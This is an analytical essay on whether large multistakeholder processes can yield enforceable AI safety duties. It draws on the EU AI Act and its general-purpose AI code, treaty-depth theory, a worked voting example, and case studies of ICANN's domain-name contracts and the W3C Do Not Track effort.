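# Can very large multistakeholder processes produce enforceable AI safety obligations?

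## What makes an obligation enforceable, and how size could matter

In a multistakeholder process, companies, governments, civil society groups and experts all take part in making rules. Such processes have produced rules for internet domain names, forests, fisheries and palm oil. *Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives on Sustainability* (de Bakker, Rasche and Ponte, 2019) cites a 2017 count in which 45 of them regulated more than 9,000 companies in over 170 countries. Some are small, but very large ones have several hundred or more registered participants or voting members, and people have long worried that a rule that has to suit so many ends up requiring little of anyone.

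The European Union has run a process of this size for artificial intelligence. Its 2024 AI Act places broadly worded duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and power products such as chatbots. A separate document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU code), sets out in detail how a provider can meet those duties. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, has had the power to enforce the duties. Legal control of the most capable models therefore depends in part on a text that a very large group contributed to. Can a process that large produce enforceable duties, and does its size make them weaker or stronger?

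### The terms

An obligation is a statement of what a named kind of party must do, precise enough for someone to recognise a breach. "A developer must test each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and must send the regulator the results before release" is an obligation, while "Developers should take safety seriously" is too vague to be one. An obligation is enforceable when some party can establish a breach and penalise it, as a regulator can if it has the power to demand the test records and fine the developer.

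Stringency is how demanding a rule is. *Do Private Regulations 'Ratchet Up?'*, a comparison of American forest certification programmes, divides it into scope, prescriptiveness and performance level. For the testing rule above, scope is the range of models that need a test, prescriptiveness is how exactly the rule specifies the tests, and performance level is the result that would stop a release. Drafters can lower one of these without lowering the others, so a text can grow longer and more detailed while its performance level falls. Dilution is a loss of stringency between an early draft and the adopted or applied text.

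Agenda control is the power to decide which questions come up, in what order and on whose draft, and when a matter is closed. If the chair's first draft doesn't specify any test result that would stop a release, most participants will spend their time on the tests it does contain. Under consensus, a text passes when no important group sustains its objection. One small firm could block the testing rule under unanimity, while all the large developers together might fail to block it under a majority vote. Under consensus, the small firm probably couldn't block the rule but the large developers probably could, so much depends on who judges which groups are important.

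The fallback is what happens if the process reaches no agreement. Under the GATT, the 1947 trade agreement, for example, a ruling against a country needed consensus, so either party to a dispute could veto it, and members used sanctions only once in the agreement's history. The World Trade Organization reversed this fallback, so a ruling now stands unless every member agrees to reject it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, doubt that members would have accepted the deeper trade commitments of the 1990s without that change.

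In every case, it matters how many parties draft a rule and how many it binds, because either number can be much larger than the other. The states that draft a treaty are mostly the ones it binds. By contrast, academics, rightsholders and campaign groups contributed to the EU code but have no obligations under it, and its safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

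### Four ways a text gets force

A document is enforceable only if someone can impose consequences on those who ignore it, no matter how many people approved it. There are four usual ways to arrange this.

Parties can write the text into a contract. For instance, a cloud company could rent computing power to AI developers on condition that they follow a published safety code, then sue or cut off the service if they breach it. The campaign groups that helped draft the code usually could do neither, because they are not parties to the contract. A cloud company that earns a lot from a customer also has some reason not to act on a breach.

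A firm can also submit to certification, in which an outside auditor finds that it meets a standard and the certifier can later withdraw that finding. De Bakker and colleagues distinguish certification initiatives, such as Fairtrade, from principle-based ones, such as the UN Global Compact, which firms join without any verification. The auditor or certifier acts on a breach, and others can only complain to them. How much withdrawal hurts a firm depends on who insists on seeing the certificate. With oil tankers, ports could insist on it. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were three to thirty times the limit. The regime then switched to requiring separate tanks for ballast water, and ports could detain or turn away a ship without the certificate. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000. Compliance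 became almost perfect, as Downs and colleagues report from the political scientist Ronald Mitchell's research. Because the switch made breaches easier to spot and the penalty heavier at the same time, we can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

A statute can also refer to the text, as the EU's AI Act does with the EU code. Signing the code is voluntary, and the AI Office enforces the Act's duties, not the code itself. Recital 117 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Recital 117*, lets providers rely on a code to show that they comply. Providers that don't sign have to show it another way. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, interprets them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* to mean that the Office expects providers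 either to rely on the code or to show compliance another way. The requests are backed by powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

Following the code does not give a firm a presumption of conformity, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service last updated in October 2026. Only harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, give that presumption, under which the regulator starts by assuming that a firm that follows the standard obeys the law. Only the public authority can impose the fine, but other people can start the process that leads to one. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) lists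 a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers and a separate channel for companies that build on someone else's model.

The loosest arrangement is pressure from the market or from technology, where customers, investors or the makers of connected software refuse to deal with a firm that ignores the text. Anyone with something to withhold can act, but nobody is responsible for establishing a breach, so the obligation is only weakly enforceable. Coglianese's *Environmental Soft Law as a Governance Strategy* examines three voluntary programmes: the ISO 14001 standard for environmental management, forest certification, and the LEED standards for green buildings. In all three, participation was modest and the environmental effects seemed rather small. Since the programmes also offer certificates, that result should lower expectations of certification too, at least where no port authority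 or big buyer requires one. Coglianese adds that some companies adopted ISO 14001 partly in the hope of reducing the pressure for regulation, a motive that will matter for AI.

### Why size might weaken a rule, and why it might not

Suppose a process grows from twenty participants to a thousand. The argument that its rules will get weaker has four premises:

1. More participants bring a wider spread of interests, including firms for which the rule is expensive.
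2. The process works by consensus, so any important group can hold up the text.
3. Holding it up costs a reluctant group little, because failure means no rule, and the group would be content with that.
4. The people in charge of the draft want a finished document, so they cut until the objections stop.

If all four hold, the final text will be close to what the most reluctant important group would have tolerated anyway. Downs and colleagues cite the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement against marine pollution, as an example. Its members reached consensus by removing every meaningful restriction on dumping and attached no enforcement to the minimal targets that remained, and pollution increased.

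Any of the four premises can fail. The first fails if newcomers hold the same views as existing participants, because the range of views then doesn't widen. The second fails if a small team writes the text and needs nobody's consent, which is roughly how an expert-drafted code works in theory. The third fails if there is a credible threat of regulation. The fourth seems the most reliable, since an official with a deadline would nearly always rather publish something than nothing. But drafters can make the wording vague instead of lowering the standard, and that damages enforceability more than a lower standard would, because a regulator can at least measure a breach of a lax rule.

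The opposite argument is that extra participants bring expertise, scrutiny and legitimacy. Someone who has built model evaluations knows which tests a developer can pass by training for them, and a security engineer knows which promises about protecting a model's weights mean nothing in practice. A drafter working with twenty colleagues from one industry may never hear either point. Participants also watch for breaches afterwards, and a campaign group that fought for a clause will notice when a company ignores it. Lastly, firms may sign more readily, and politicians may defend a text more firmly, if their own side had a fair hearing. This matters a lot for a voluntary code, since a strict text without signatories achieves little.

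These gains seem real but uneven. Knowledge probably levels off, because the fiftieth security engineer repeats much of what the first ten said, while a single new group with a veto can still weaken the result. Watchers need somebody to report to, and in the EU the Act provides the channels, however many people helped with the code. Uptake is harder still to interpret, because a code may have many signatories and few breaches if it requires little of them. Downs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and concludes that cutting rehearsals did no harm, when the orchestras had moved to easier pieces.

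### Are broad agreements shallower?

Political scientists Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, and argue that deeper treaties need stronger punishment to hold. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and each gains from cheating on a deal to cut them. A cut of 5 per cent holds if each side answers cheating by restoring the old tariffs for two periods. The deepest cut that any punishment can sustain, even a permanent return to the old tariffs, is about 37 per cent. On this account, a group without strong enforcement can still reach and keep agreements, but only modest ones.

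The claim about numbers came in a later paper by the same three authors. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, restates the claim's logic before disputing it. Suppose eleven states are ranked by how much pollution each prefers to allow, from least to most, and members vote on one limit for all. If all eleven join, the middle state, the sixth, decides the limit. If only the first five join, the third decides, and the limit is tighter.

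Gilligan replies that the result comes from the single limit. Treaties often give members different targets, as the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases did. Gilligan models a bargain in which a proposer offers each state its own target. In one numerical case, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five reduces the total to about 2.2. A treaty that excludes the fifth state reduces it only to about 3.5, because that state still emits 2 and the other four cut less than they would in the five-state treaty. Once the fifth state offers even a small reduction, the others gain from the treaty, and the proposer can ask more of them in return.

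The model has weaknesses too. It requires every invited state to accept before anything takes effect, which rules out free riding by assumption, even though the dirtiest state in the numerical case would be better off outside. It also gives a large advantage to the state that makes the offer. With five identical states, the proposer cuts its own emissions to 0.49 and gets the other four to cut theirs to 0.25 each. The two camps also interpret the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals differently. For Gilligan, the protocol shows that founders need not keep membership narrow, because it began with states that accounted for 82 per cent of world consumption. Downs and colleagues had earlier cited research suggesting that it mostly formalised cuts that polluters were already willing to make.

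Later work has mostly complicated the question. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, argue that depth has several dimensions, so a single trade-off between depth and participation is too simple. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, see a trade-off in first agreements among many states but expect none in follow-up agreements. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the GATT and WTO, separates what members promise on paper from how much more they trade.

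An AI safety code falls somewhere between the two models. Gilligan accepts that a single common policy is a fair assumption for some EU decisions, especially the common currency, and a safety threshold for every advanced model on the European market looks similar. But a code can also set heavier duties for some providers than for others, as the EU code does. The bigger difference is that states in these models vote on limits they will have to obey, while most of the thousand contributors to the EU code faced no such limits. Treaty results about membership therefore apply much better to the firms under the code than to the other contributors.

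### A worked example

Suppose five blocs are negotiating a rule whose stringency runs from 0 (no rule) to 10. The blocs will accept at most 8, 7, 6, 4 and 2, and the drafters want the strictest text that can pass. Under unanimity they get 2, because the last bloc rejects anything higher. Under a simple majority they get 6, which the first three blocs accept. Consensus could produce 2 or 4, depending on whether the chair counts the last bloc as important.

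Now a sixth bloc joins, and a majority means four votes out of six.

| Sixth bloc accepts at most | Result under unanimity | Result under majority |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |

Under unanimity, a newcomer can lower the result but never raise it, while under majority rule the effect depends on who joins. A lenient sixth bloc lowers the result from 6. A strict one leaves it at 6, because the number of votes needed rises from three to four. If a seventh bloc then joins and both newcomers accept 9, four votes are still enough and the result rises to 7. The number of participants alone has no effect here, since a thousand participants divided into the original five blocs, with one vote per bloc, would produce the original result.

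Now suppose a regulator is certain to impose 7 if the talks fail. The bloc that refused anything above 2 preferred no rule, but that is no longer possible, so it will accept any text up to 7, as will the blocs at 4 and 6. Unanimity then allows 7 instead of 2. If the blocs think there is only a one-half chance that the regulator will act, and each extra point of stringency costs them the same, every limit moves halfway from its original value towards 7. The limits become 7.5, 7, 6.5, 5.5 and 4.5, and unanimity gives 4.5. A weak fallback does harm, because if the regulator is certain to impose 1, no bloc that counts only its costs will accept more than 1.

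Article 56 of the AI Act contained a fallback of this sort. The Commission could write common rules if no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. The article did not require the Commission to do so or set a level of strictness, so providers had to guess how likely such rules were and how strict they would be.

The example assumes that one number can measure stringency, though a real text can be broad in scope and set a low bar. It assumes that the blocs know their limits, state them honestly and stay in the process after losing a vote, though a company facing a voluntary code need not stay. It applies one level to all blocs. If each bloc could take on its own limit, as in Gilligan's treaty, the original five would average 5.4 and a lenient newcomer would not weaken the others' obligations. The example assumes that the drafters want strictness. If they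 wanted 1, they could have it under either voting rule, since all five blocs accept 1. It also treats a rule at 6 as no harder to enforce than a rule at 2. In the tariff model, the temptation to cheat rises with the ambition of the deal, so a majority that votes for 6 without also providing inspectors and penalties may get less than 6 in practice.

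## ICANN: domain-name policies written into contracts

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names. It has run a multistakeholder process since the late 1990s. Anyone can comment on its draft policies, and its public meetings draw well over a thousand people. Unlike most such bodies, ICANN requires companies that want to sell domain names to sign contracts that oblige them to obey its policies. It is therefore one of the places where a very large process is most likely to produce enforceable duties.

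### Why companies sign

When someone types example.org, their computer finds the site by starting from the root zone, a master list of top-level domains (the last part of a name, such as .org or .com). Each top-level domain has one registry, a company that keeps the database of its names. Other companies, called registrars, sell the names to the public. ICANN designates the registry for every generic top-level domain, which includes .com and .org but not country domains such as .fr. A top-level domain that isn't in the root zone doesn't work for ordinary users, so a company that wants to run a generic one needs a contract with ICANN before it has anything to sell.

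Registrars also depend on ICANN. The *Registry Agreement* (2026), which VeriSign signed with ICANN in July 2026 to run the new ending .web, requires the company to sell names only through ICANN-accredited registrars. A registrar without accreditation therefore cannot get .web names to sell, whereas a timber company can still sell timber without a certificate. Nobody keeps a comparable list of approved AI models, although a regulator that can bar a model from its market has some of the same leverage.

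The contract also requires VeriSign to follow every "consensus policy" already in force and every one that ICANN later adopts through its own procedure. VeriSign can't negotiate these individually, but if it objects strongly enough to a policy, it can give up the domain with 180 days' notice.

### The picket fence

Few companies would accept such a clause without a limit, and the limit dates from the first contracts. In 1998 Network Solutions, which VeriSign later bought, was the only registry and the only registrar for .com, .net and .org. The US Department of Commerce recognised ICANN as the new coordinating body in February 1999, and the three parties signed negotiated contracts in November. According to *ICANN's Picket Fence* (2019), a set of slides on this history, ICANN needed room to impose new obligations as problems arose, while the companies needed some predictability. They settled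 on a list of subjects on which ICANN can make binding policy, which insiders call the picket fence. For most other subjects, ICANN needs a company's agreement. ICANN also promised to cover Network Solutions against legal claims that arose solely from obeying later policies.

The subjects that consensus policies can cover are mostly technical. In the .web contract they include the security and stability of the domain name system, performance standards for registries, accurate information about who holds a name, and disputes over registration. They exclude disputes over how someone uses a name, so ICANN can make a policy on who should hold a name but not, in general, on what the website contains. The contract also bars consensus policies from limiting the price of a registry's services, changing the fees the registry pays ICANN, altering the terms for renewing or ending the contract, or changing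 the limits on consensus policies.

### One policy from start to finish

The current policy on registration data went through every step of the chain. The 1999 contracts required registrars to publish each buyer's name, postal address and other contact details. In May 2018 the EU's new data protection law made that legally risky, so ICANN's Board used its emergency power to adopt a temporary policy. The Board can do this by a two-thirds vote if the stability or security of the system requires it, and the policy binds companies at once. It lasts at most a year, and the Board must immediately start the ordinary process.

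Under *Annex A* to ICANN's bylaws, that process normally begins with an issue report. Staff have 45 days to write a first version, which describes the problem and who is affected and includes the General Counsel's opinion on whether the subject is within ICANN's remit. They then take public comments and write a final version. The registration-data process used a faster procedure, available for subjects that already have enough background material, and replaced the issue report with a shorter scoping document.

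A team of about thirty people from companies, business users, civil society and governments then wrote an initial report, took comments and produced a final report in February 2019. The Council of the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), the part of ICANN that makes policy for generic domains, approved it in March. The Board voted on the report's 29 recommendations in May 2019 (ICANN, 2026). It did not accept the twelfth recommendation in full, so the Council sent back a supplemental version, which the Board adopted in February 2022.

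Staff worked with volunteers to turn the recommendations into an operating text, which ICANN published in February 2024. Registries and registrars had to comply from August 2025. They didn't sign anything new, because their contracts already obliged them to follow any policy the procedure produced. The mass process created a binding duty in this case, but it took seven years and started from a temporary rule that the Board had imposed by itself.

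### Twenty votes

Twenty people vote on a policy in the Council, however many comment on it. ICANN's *Article 11 Generic Names Supporting Organization* (2018) divides them into two houses. The contracted house has seven votes: three for registries, three for registrars and one for an independent appointee. The non-contracted house has thirteen: six for commercial users, six for non-commercial users and one for another appointee. The thresholds are fractions of each house, which give the following numbers if everyone votes.

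| Decision | Votes needed in the contracted and non-contracted houses | Other ways to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an issue report | 2 and 4 | 4 contracted votes alone, or 7 non-contracted votes alone |
| Start a policy process, or approve its charter, on a subject within ICANN's remit | 3 and 5 | 5 contracted votes alone, or 9 non-contracted votes alone |
| Approve a recommendation by simple majority | 4 and 7 | None |
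| Approve a recommendation by supermajority | 5 and 9 | 6 and 7, or 4 and 10 |

Nine members of the non-contracted house can start a policy process even if every registry and registrar objects. Passing a recommendation is harder, because any four votes in the contracted house can block it. Registries and registrars have three votes each, so neither group can block a recommendation alone. If all three registries vote no, a recommendation can still pass by supermajority with the other four contracted votes and ten from the non-contracted house.

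The companies that must obey the policy can therefore veto it together but not individually. In the worked example of five blocs, this is closer to consensus than to unanimity. The Council's rules also determine which objections count by fixing the number of seats in advance, so a group can't gain votes by sending more people.

The recommendation then goes to the Board. If it passed by a supermajority, the Board must adopt it unless more than two-thirds of Board members find that the policy is not in the best interests of ICANN or its community. If it passed with less support, a simple majority of the Board can reject it. In either case, the Board must explain a rejection, and the Council can affirm or change its recommendation and send it back.

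### Who controls the agenda

The Council charters each working group, so it decides which questions the group may answer. The group's chair judges how much agreement each recommendation has, on a scale from full consensus to divergence. Members who think the chair has misjudged the level of agreement can appeal, but the burden of appealing is on them.

Staff can't vote, but they influence policy by writing the issue report, summarising the public comments and drafting much of the operating text at the end. Their greatest influence comes from the ICANN General Counsel's opinion on whether a subject is within ICANN's remit, which in effect decides how much support is needed to start the process. A third of each house is enough if the subject is within the remit, but the Council needs a supermajority if it isn't. The Board can also request an issue report, and the Council must then start the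 process without a vote.

The level of consensus required for a "consensus policy" has also changed over time. In December 2002, ICANN adopted new bylaws that ended the operations of its earlier body for domain-name policy, as the GNSO Council recorded in its new rules of procedure. If the Council failed to reach a supermajority, the new bylaws let the Board act by majority vote, so the Board could make policy on a question that had divided the community.

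Some companies' contracts protected them by defining consensus as "a two-thirds vote of the council". The bylaws still require a supermajority before a recommendation can impose new obligations under such a clause. VeriSign's .web contract sets no threshold. It defines consensus policies as those ICANN establishes through the procedure in its bylaws, and allows ICANN to revise that procedure. Today a recommendation with a simple majority in each house goes to the Board, which can reject it or let it through by majority vote. This is stricter than the 2002 rule because it requires at least four votes from the contracted parties' house. But companies' firmest protection is the list of subjects that consensus policies may cover, which no consensus policy can change.

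### Duties that came from elsewhere

Many of the stronger duties in ICANN's contracts did not come through this process. In April 2013 the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), which represents governments at ICANN, asked for safeguards in the hundreds of new top-level domains about to open. ICANN responded by adding public interest commitments to the new contracts. No GNSO working group drafted them. One obliges a registry to check periodically whether names in its domain are being used for security threats, and to keep statistics on what it finds. Another part sets up a panel to hear complaints, and ICANN can end a contract on 30 days' notice after a panel's determination, although the registry can challenge that.

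The duty to act against abuse is a clearer test, because ICANN has published the duty's history in detail. Until 2024, registrars only had to "take reasonable and prompt steps to investigate and respond appropriately" to abuse reports. In *Registries and registrars vote 'Yes' to new DNS abuse rules*, an article on the trade news site Domain Incite, Murphy (2023) calls that wording vague and barely enforceable. A registrar could look into a report, do nothing and claim that this was an appropriate response.

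In November 2022 the groups representing registries and registrars proposed strengthening the contracts. According to ICANN's *2024 Global Amendments to the 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2024), they also proposed limits on the talks, and ICANN agreed. The new duties would not cover website content or access to registration data, and neither group would have to pass requirements on to the other. ICANN and the companies then negotiated a draft and published it for comment in May 2023.

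When a registry or registrar has actionable evidence that a domain is being used for abuse, the new text requires it to act promptly to stop or disrupt that abuse. Abuse means malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), phishing, pharming (diverting users to fake sites) and spam that delivers any of these. The text does not specify the action or set a deadline. The negotiators considered a more prescriptive version and rejected it, because the same response can be wrong in different cases. Shutting down a domain that criminals registered for phishing harms nobody else, but shutting down a hospital's hacked website does. A fixed deadline might also give companies a reason to wait when they should act at once. These are good reasons, though they also suit companies that prefer discretion. On stringency, the amendments raised the performance level but left prescriptiveness low. ICANN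 issued an advisory with worked examples to partly make up for the lack of prescription.

Only registries and registrars voted on the amendments. The registry amendment needed approval from registries that paid two-thirds of all registry fees to ICANN, and also from a majority counted with one vote for each top-level domain. The registrar amendment needed approval from registrars that managed 90 per cent of registered names, after an adjustment to spread the weight more evenly. Not voting counted as a no. Voting opened on 9 October 2023, the amendments cleared every threshold by 7 November, and the Board approved them in January 2024. They took effect on 5 April 2024, about seventeen months after the first proposal.

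A negotiation between ICANN and the companies it regulates produced a stronger duty in less than a quarter of the time that the registration-data policy took. That seems to contradict the usual worry about industry drafting its own rules. One explanation is that the companies could not count on a refusal ending the matter, although the process for overriding one is slow. If registries vote an amendment down, the Board can send the subject to the GNSO, and if that fails it can impose the amendment by a two-thirds vote. The Board must show a compelling public interest and choose the least restrictive means available, and the companies can propose an alternative or go to arbitration. Governments had also been asking for action on abuse for years. The companies probably judged that a duty they helped to write, and that excluded content and registration data, was better than what might come later.

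The wider community contributed something, since governments kept the subject on the agenda and the public comment period let outsiders object. The broader process is now building on the negotiated duty. The GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for ICANN's June 2026 meeting, includes sessions with a GNSO working group on abuse policy. If that group finishes, its work will show whether twenty voters and a long comment process can define more precisely a duty that a few dozen negotiators left open.

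### An agreement with little to show for it

The proposed system for access to registration data shows the opposite problem. Once registrars stopped publishing most buyers' details, police officers, trademark owners and security researchers needed another way to get them. In its second phase, the registration-data team made 18 recommendations for a System for Standardized Access/Disclosure (SSAD), a central place to send requests. The Council approved them by supermajority in September 2020, although the members representing business users and trademark owners voted no because they thought the system would give those groups too little.

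Under the bylaws, the Board should then have adopted the recommendations unless more than two-thirds of its members objected. But the bylaws set no deadline for a decision and say only that the Board should take up a recommendation as soon as feasible. According to the GNSO Council, the Board asked staff in March 2021 to study how the system would work, and received their assessment in January 2022. The Council then asked the Board to pause while staff tried out a simpler service. That pilot, the Registration Data Request Service, passes requests to registrars, who choose whether to take part.

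The pilot's standing committee eventually recommended that the Council ask the Board not to adopt any of the 18 recommendations, because a formal refusal would let the Council write new ones. Payne (2026) made that request for the Council in a letter to the Board, *GNSO Council Dialogue with ICANN Board*. Sinha (2026), who chairs the Board, confirmed in March that the Board would not adopt the recommendations in their current state. The GAC, which represents governments, had warned that a blanket rejection might put all of the work in doubt. The Goldstein Report, a newsletter on domain names, noted that by June 2026 a new team was working on replacements and the Board had extended the pilot to December 2027.

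Six years after the Council's vote, no registrar has a duty to use a common system. Nobody defeated the proposal, but few participants were ready to fight for it, because the people who wanted the data thought the system too weak and the staff's study raised doubts about its cost and likely use. The Council's supermajority was a poor predictor of how many groups would defend the result when it became expensive.

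### How ICANN enforces the contracts

ICANN can audit a registry up to twice a year, or up to four times a year after two failed audits. To end a registry's contract over an ordinary breach, ICANN has to give notice, allow 30 days for a remedy, win a ruling from an arbitrator or court, and allow another ten days. If a registry breaks the contract repeatedly and wilfully, ICANN can ask the arbitrators for punitive damages or a temporary stop on new sales. The .web contract expressly creates no obligations to third parties, so a phishing victim can only complain to ICANN.

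ICANN closes most complaints without contacting the company concerned. ICANN (2026) received 23,900 complaints about registrars between August 2025 and July 2026. In the same months it closed 19,260 as out of scope and sent registrars 2,103 first notices and 268 second notices. The monthly totals are a poor measure of misconduct. Complaints jumped to 4,942 in April 2026, but ICANN closed 6,421 as out of scope in May. Complaints about registries follow the same pattern. Of the 455 abuse complaints about registries in its 2025 figures, ICANN closed 427 before contacting the registry. It sent 17 first inquiries and issued no breach notice.

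The abuse duty has made some difference, although those figures look weak. ICANN reported that in the duty's first six months, compliance staff opened 192 investigations and sent formal breach notices to one registry and one registrar. NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026), a summary by an accredited registrar, gives ICANN's totals to April 2026: nearly 530 investigations, more than 480 of them resolved, and more than 25,000 abusive domains dealt with as a direct result. ICANN told the GNSO Council that its early enforcement actions all rested on requirements that did not exist before the amendments. That is fairly good evidence that clearer wording made the duty enforceable, but it doesn't show that abuse fell, since criminals can register new names cheaply and the total counts only domains that investigations reached.

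ICANN has since begun to look for breaches itself. Its first registry audit to test the new duties ran from October 2024 to October 2025. In April 2026 it presented the *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026), a plan to find companies that complaints and audits would miss. ICANN also publishes better data. CircleID's *ICANN’s New Data Sharpens the Picture of DNS-abuse Enforcement* (2026) explains that the new figures distinguish allegations from complaints that staff found actionable, and domains that criminals registered from legitimate ones they hacked.

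ICANN's heaviest penalty, terminating a registrar's contract, falls mostly on companies that don't pay their fees. ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026) lists termination notices sent to eleven registrars in April 2026 after they failed to remedy earlier breaches, mainly overdue accreditation fees, along with missing documents. Murphy (2026) observes that almost every breach notice alleges unpaid fees. He also describes a group of registrars that ICANN failed to reach in late 2024, left alone throughout 2025 and returned to in January 2026. In the same month he reported on a fast-growing registrar about half of whose domains were abusive, according to ICANN. The flexible wording of the contracts explains some of this imbalance, because an unpaid invoice is easy to prove, while showing that a registrar failed to act "promptly" and "appropriately" takes an investigation.

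### Capture, and the fight over .org prices

Critics have long argued that the companies ICANN regulates have captured it. The companies pay the fees that fund it, hold a joint veto in the Council and negotiate contracts with its staff. ICANN's defenders point to two checks in its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022). An independent review panel of outside arbitrators can rule on whether ICANN has broken its bylaws. And since 2016, when the US government gave up its remaining oversight role, ICANN's main constituent bodies have been able to act together as the "Empowered Community" to reject budgets and bylaw changes, remove directors and recall the whole Board.

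Until 2019, ICANN's contracts for .org and .info limited increases in the wholesale price to 10 per cent a year. ICANN then proposed new contracts without that limit. The public comment period drew more than 3,200 responses, according to BTW Media, and most of them opposed the change. Staff signed the new contracts anyway, without a formal Board decision. Namecheap, a large registrar that buys these names wholesale, asked for an independent review.

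Hendrix, Kim and Siefarth (2022), in *Final Declaration of the Independent Review Process Panel*, decided largely in Namecheap's favour. They found that removing the caps was a policy decision that staff could not take without the Board, and that ICANN had failed in its duties of openness and transparency. Murphy (2023), in *IRP panel tells ICANN to stop being so secretive, again*, calls ICANN's record before such panels dismal, which suggests that the panels are independent.

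Namecheap wanted the panel to cancel the contracts, but the panel instead recommended that ICANN commission an economic study, decide whether the caps should return and, if so, talk to the registries. The Board paid Namecheap's costs of the review, commissioned the study and decided in November 2024 to keep the contracts as they were. Namecheap had already gone to court, and in February 2025 it won a ruling that the panel's findings were valid. But the judge refused Namecheap's request to make ICANN approach the registries about price controls, because ICANN had considered the recommendations and there was "nothing for this Court to enforce" (ruling quoted in Murphy, 2025). Namecheap ended a second review case in November 2025 but kept the right to file again, according to *Namecheap abandons fight for .org price caps* (Murphy, 2026).

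The Empowered Community could not do much more. None of its powers covers an individual registry's contract. It could have recalled the Board, but the GNSO supports a recall only by supermajority, so four votes from the contracted parties can block its support. A new consensus policy would not have helped either, because consensus policies cannot set prices. Even if all 3,200 commenters had sat on a working group and agreed on a price cap, the registries would have had no duty to accept it.

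The case is weaker evidence of harm than it first appears. Murphy notes that the nonprofit registry for .org has not raised its price since 2019. The commercial registry for .info has raised its price every year, from $10.84 to $19 in 2025, but six increases under the old cap of 10 per cent a year would have allowed about $19.20. Buyers did lose the assurance that prices could not rise faster than the cap, and the review panel had no power to restore it.

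## Do Not Track: an internet standard that failed, and the legal signal that followed

ICANN can bind companies because they need a place in the root zone. Most bodies that write internet standards have nothing comparable to withhold. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a membership organisation, publishes technical standards that browser makers and websites can choose whether to follow. From 2011 to 2019, one of its working groups tried to settle a privacy dispute between advertisers and consumer groups by writing such a standard. The group finished a text, but few companies adopted it.

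Do Not Track is a line of technical information that a browser can send with each web request to signal that the user prefers not to be tracked. Many of these requests go to companies the user never chose to visit, such as an advertising network whose code is embedded in a news site. If the network recognises the same browser on hundreds of sites, it can build a profile of what that person reads and buys. The signal blocks nothing by itself, so its effect depends on what the recipient does.

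In 2007 consumer groups proposed a national Do Not Track list, modelled on the US register of people who don't want sales calls. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, called for an industry-led version in July 2010. Browser makers soon began to add a Do Not Track signal, which took Mozilla only thirteen lines of code. Browsers were already sending the signal when the working group first met in September 2011, but nobody had agreed what it meant.

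### Who took part

By March 2014 the group listed 99 participants from 42 organisations, plus seven invited experts. It had held 105 teleconferences and eight meetings in person, according to *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* (Tene and Hughes, 2014). Tene and Hughes both worked for the International Association of Privacy Professionals and interviewed people from several sides of the talks. The group was not a very large process, with about a tenth as many participants as the EU code later drew, but it is still a useful case because it suffered from the delay, deadlock and walkouts that people often blame on size.

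The members included browser makers, advertising companies and their trade associations, telecoms firms, academics and privacy campaigners. W3C charged large companies more than $68,000 to take part, and smaller companies and large campaign groups $7,900. Only the invited experts, whom the chairs chose, paid nothing. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of American advertising bodies, attended alongside several of its member associations and some of those associations' member companies. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher and invited expert, told Tene and Hughes that the advertisers wanted many representatives in the group mainly to prevent any agreement they disliked. Some industry participants complained instead that the fees and travel left the talks to a few multinationals.

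### The dispute over "tracking"

The group grew out of a workshop at Princeton in April 2011, where about a hundred people tried to define tracking. They voted by humming, a custom in internet engineering that lets a chair gauge opinion without counting votes. Some wanted the word to cover all logging of a user's visits, some only profiling by advertisers, and some a definition in between. Preferences were split roughly evenly among the three. When the organisers asked which options were unacceptable, nobody objected to starting from the middle one, and W3C's *Web Tracking and User Privacy Workshop* called this a "rather shocking level of agreement".

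Two years later the group was choosing between two texts that differed on this point. W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013), which the chairs wrote, sets out both. Suppose someone reads about holidays in Hawaii on four unrelated sites, and the same advertising network has code on all of them. Under the chairs' draft of June 2013, the network was tracking if it kept any record it could associate with that person's browser, although the draft allowed some uses. Under the DAA's proposal, only keeping the list of sites and pages counted as tracking. The network could delete that list, attach a score for "interest in Hawaii" to the same browser and go on showing holiday advertisements. Aleecia McDonald, a former chair, objected that the proposal restricted companies less than the DAA's existing opt-out programme did.

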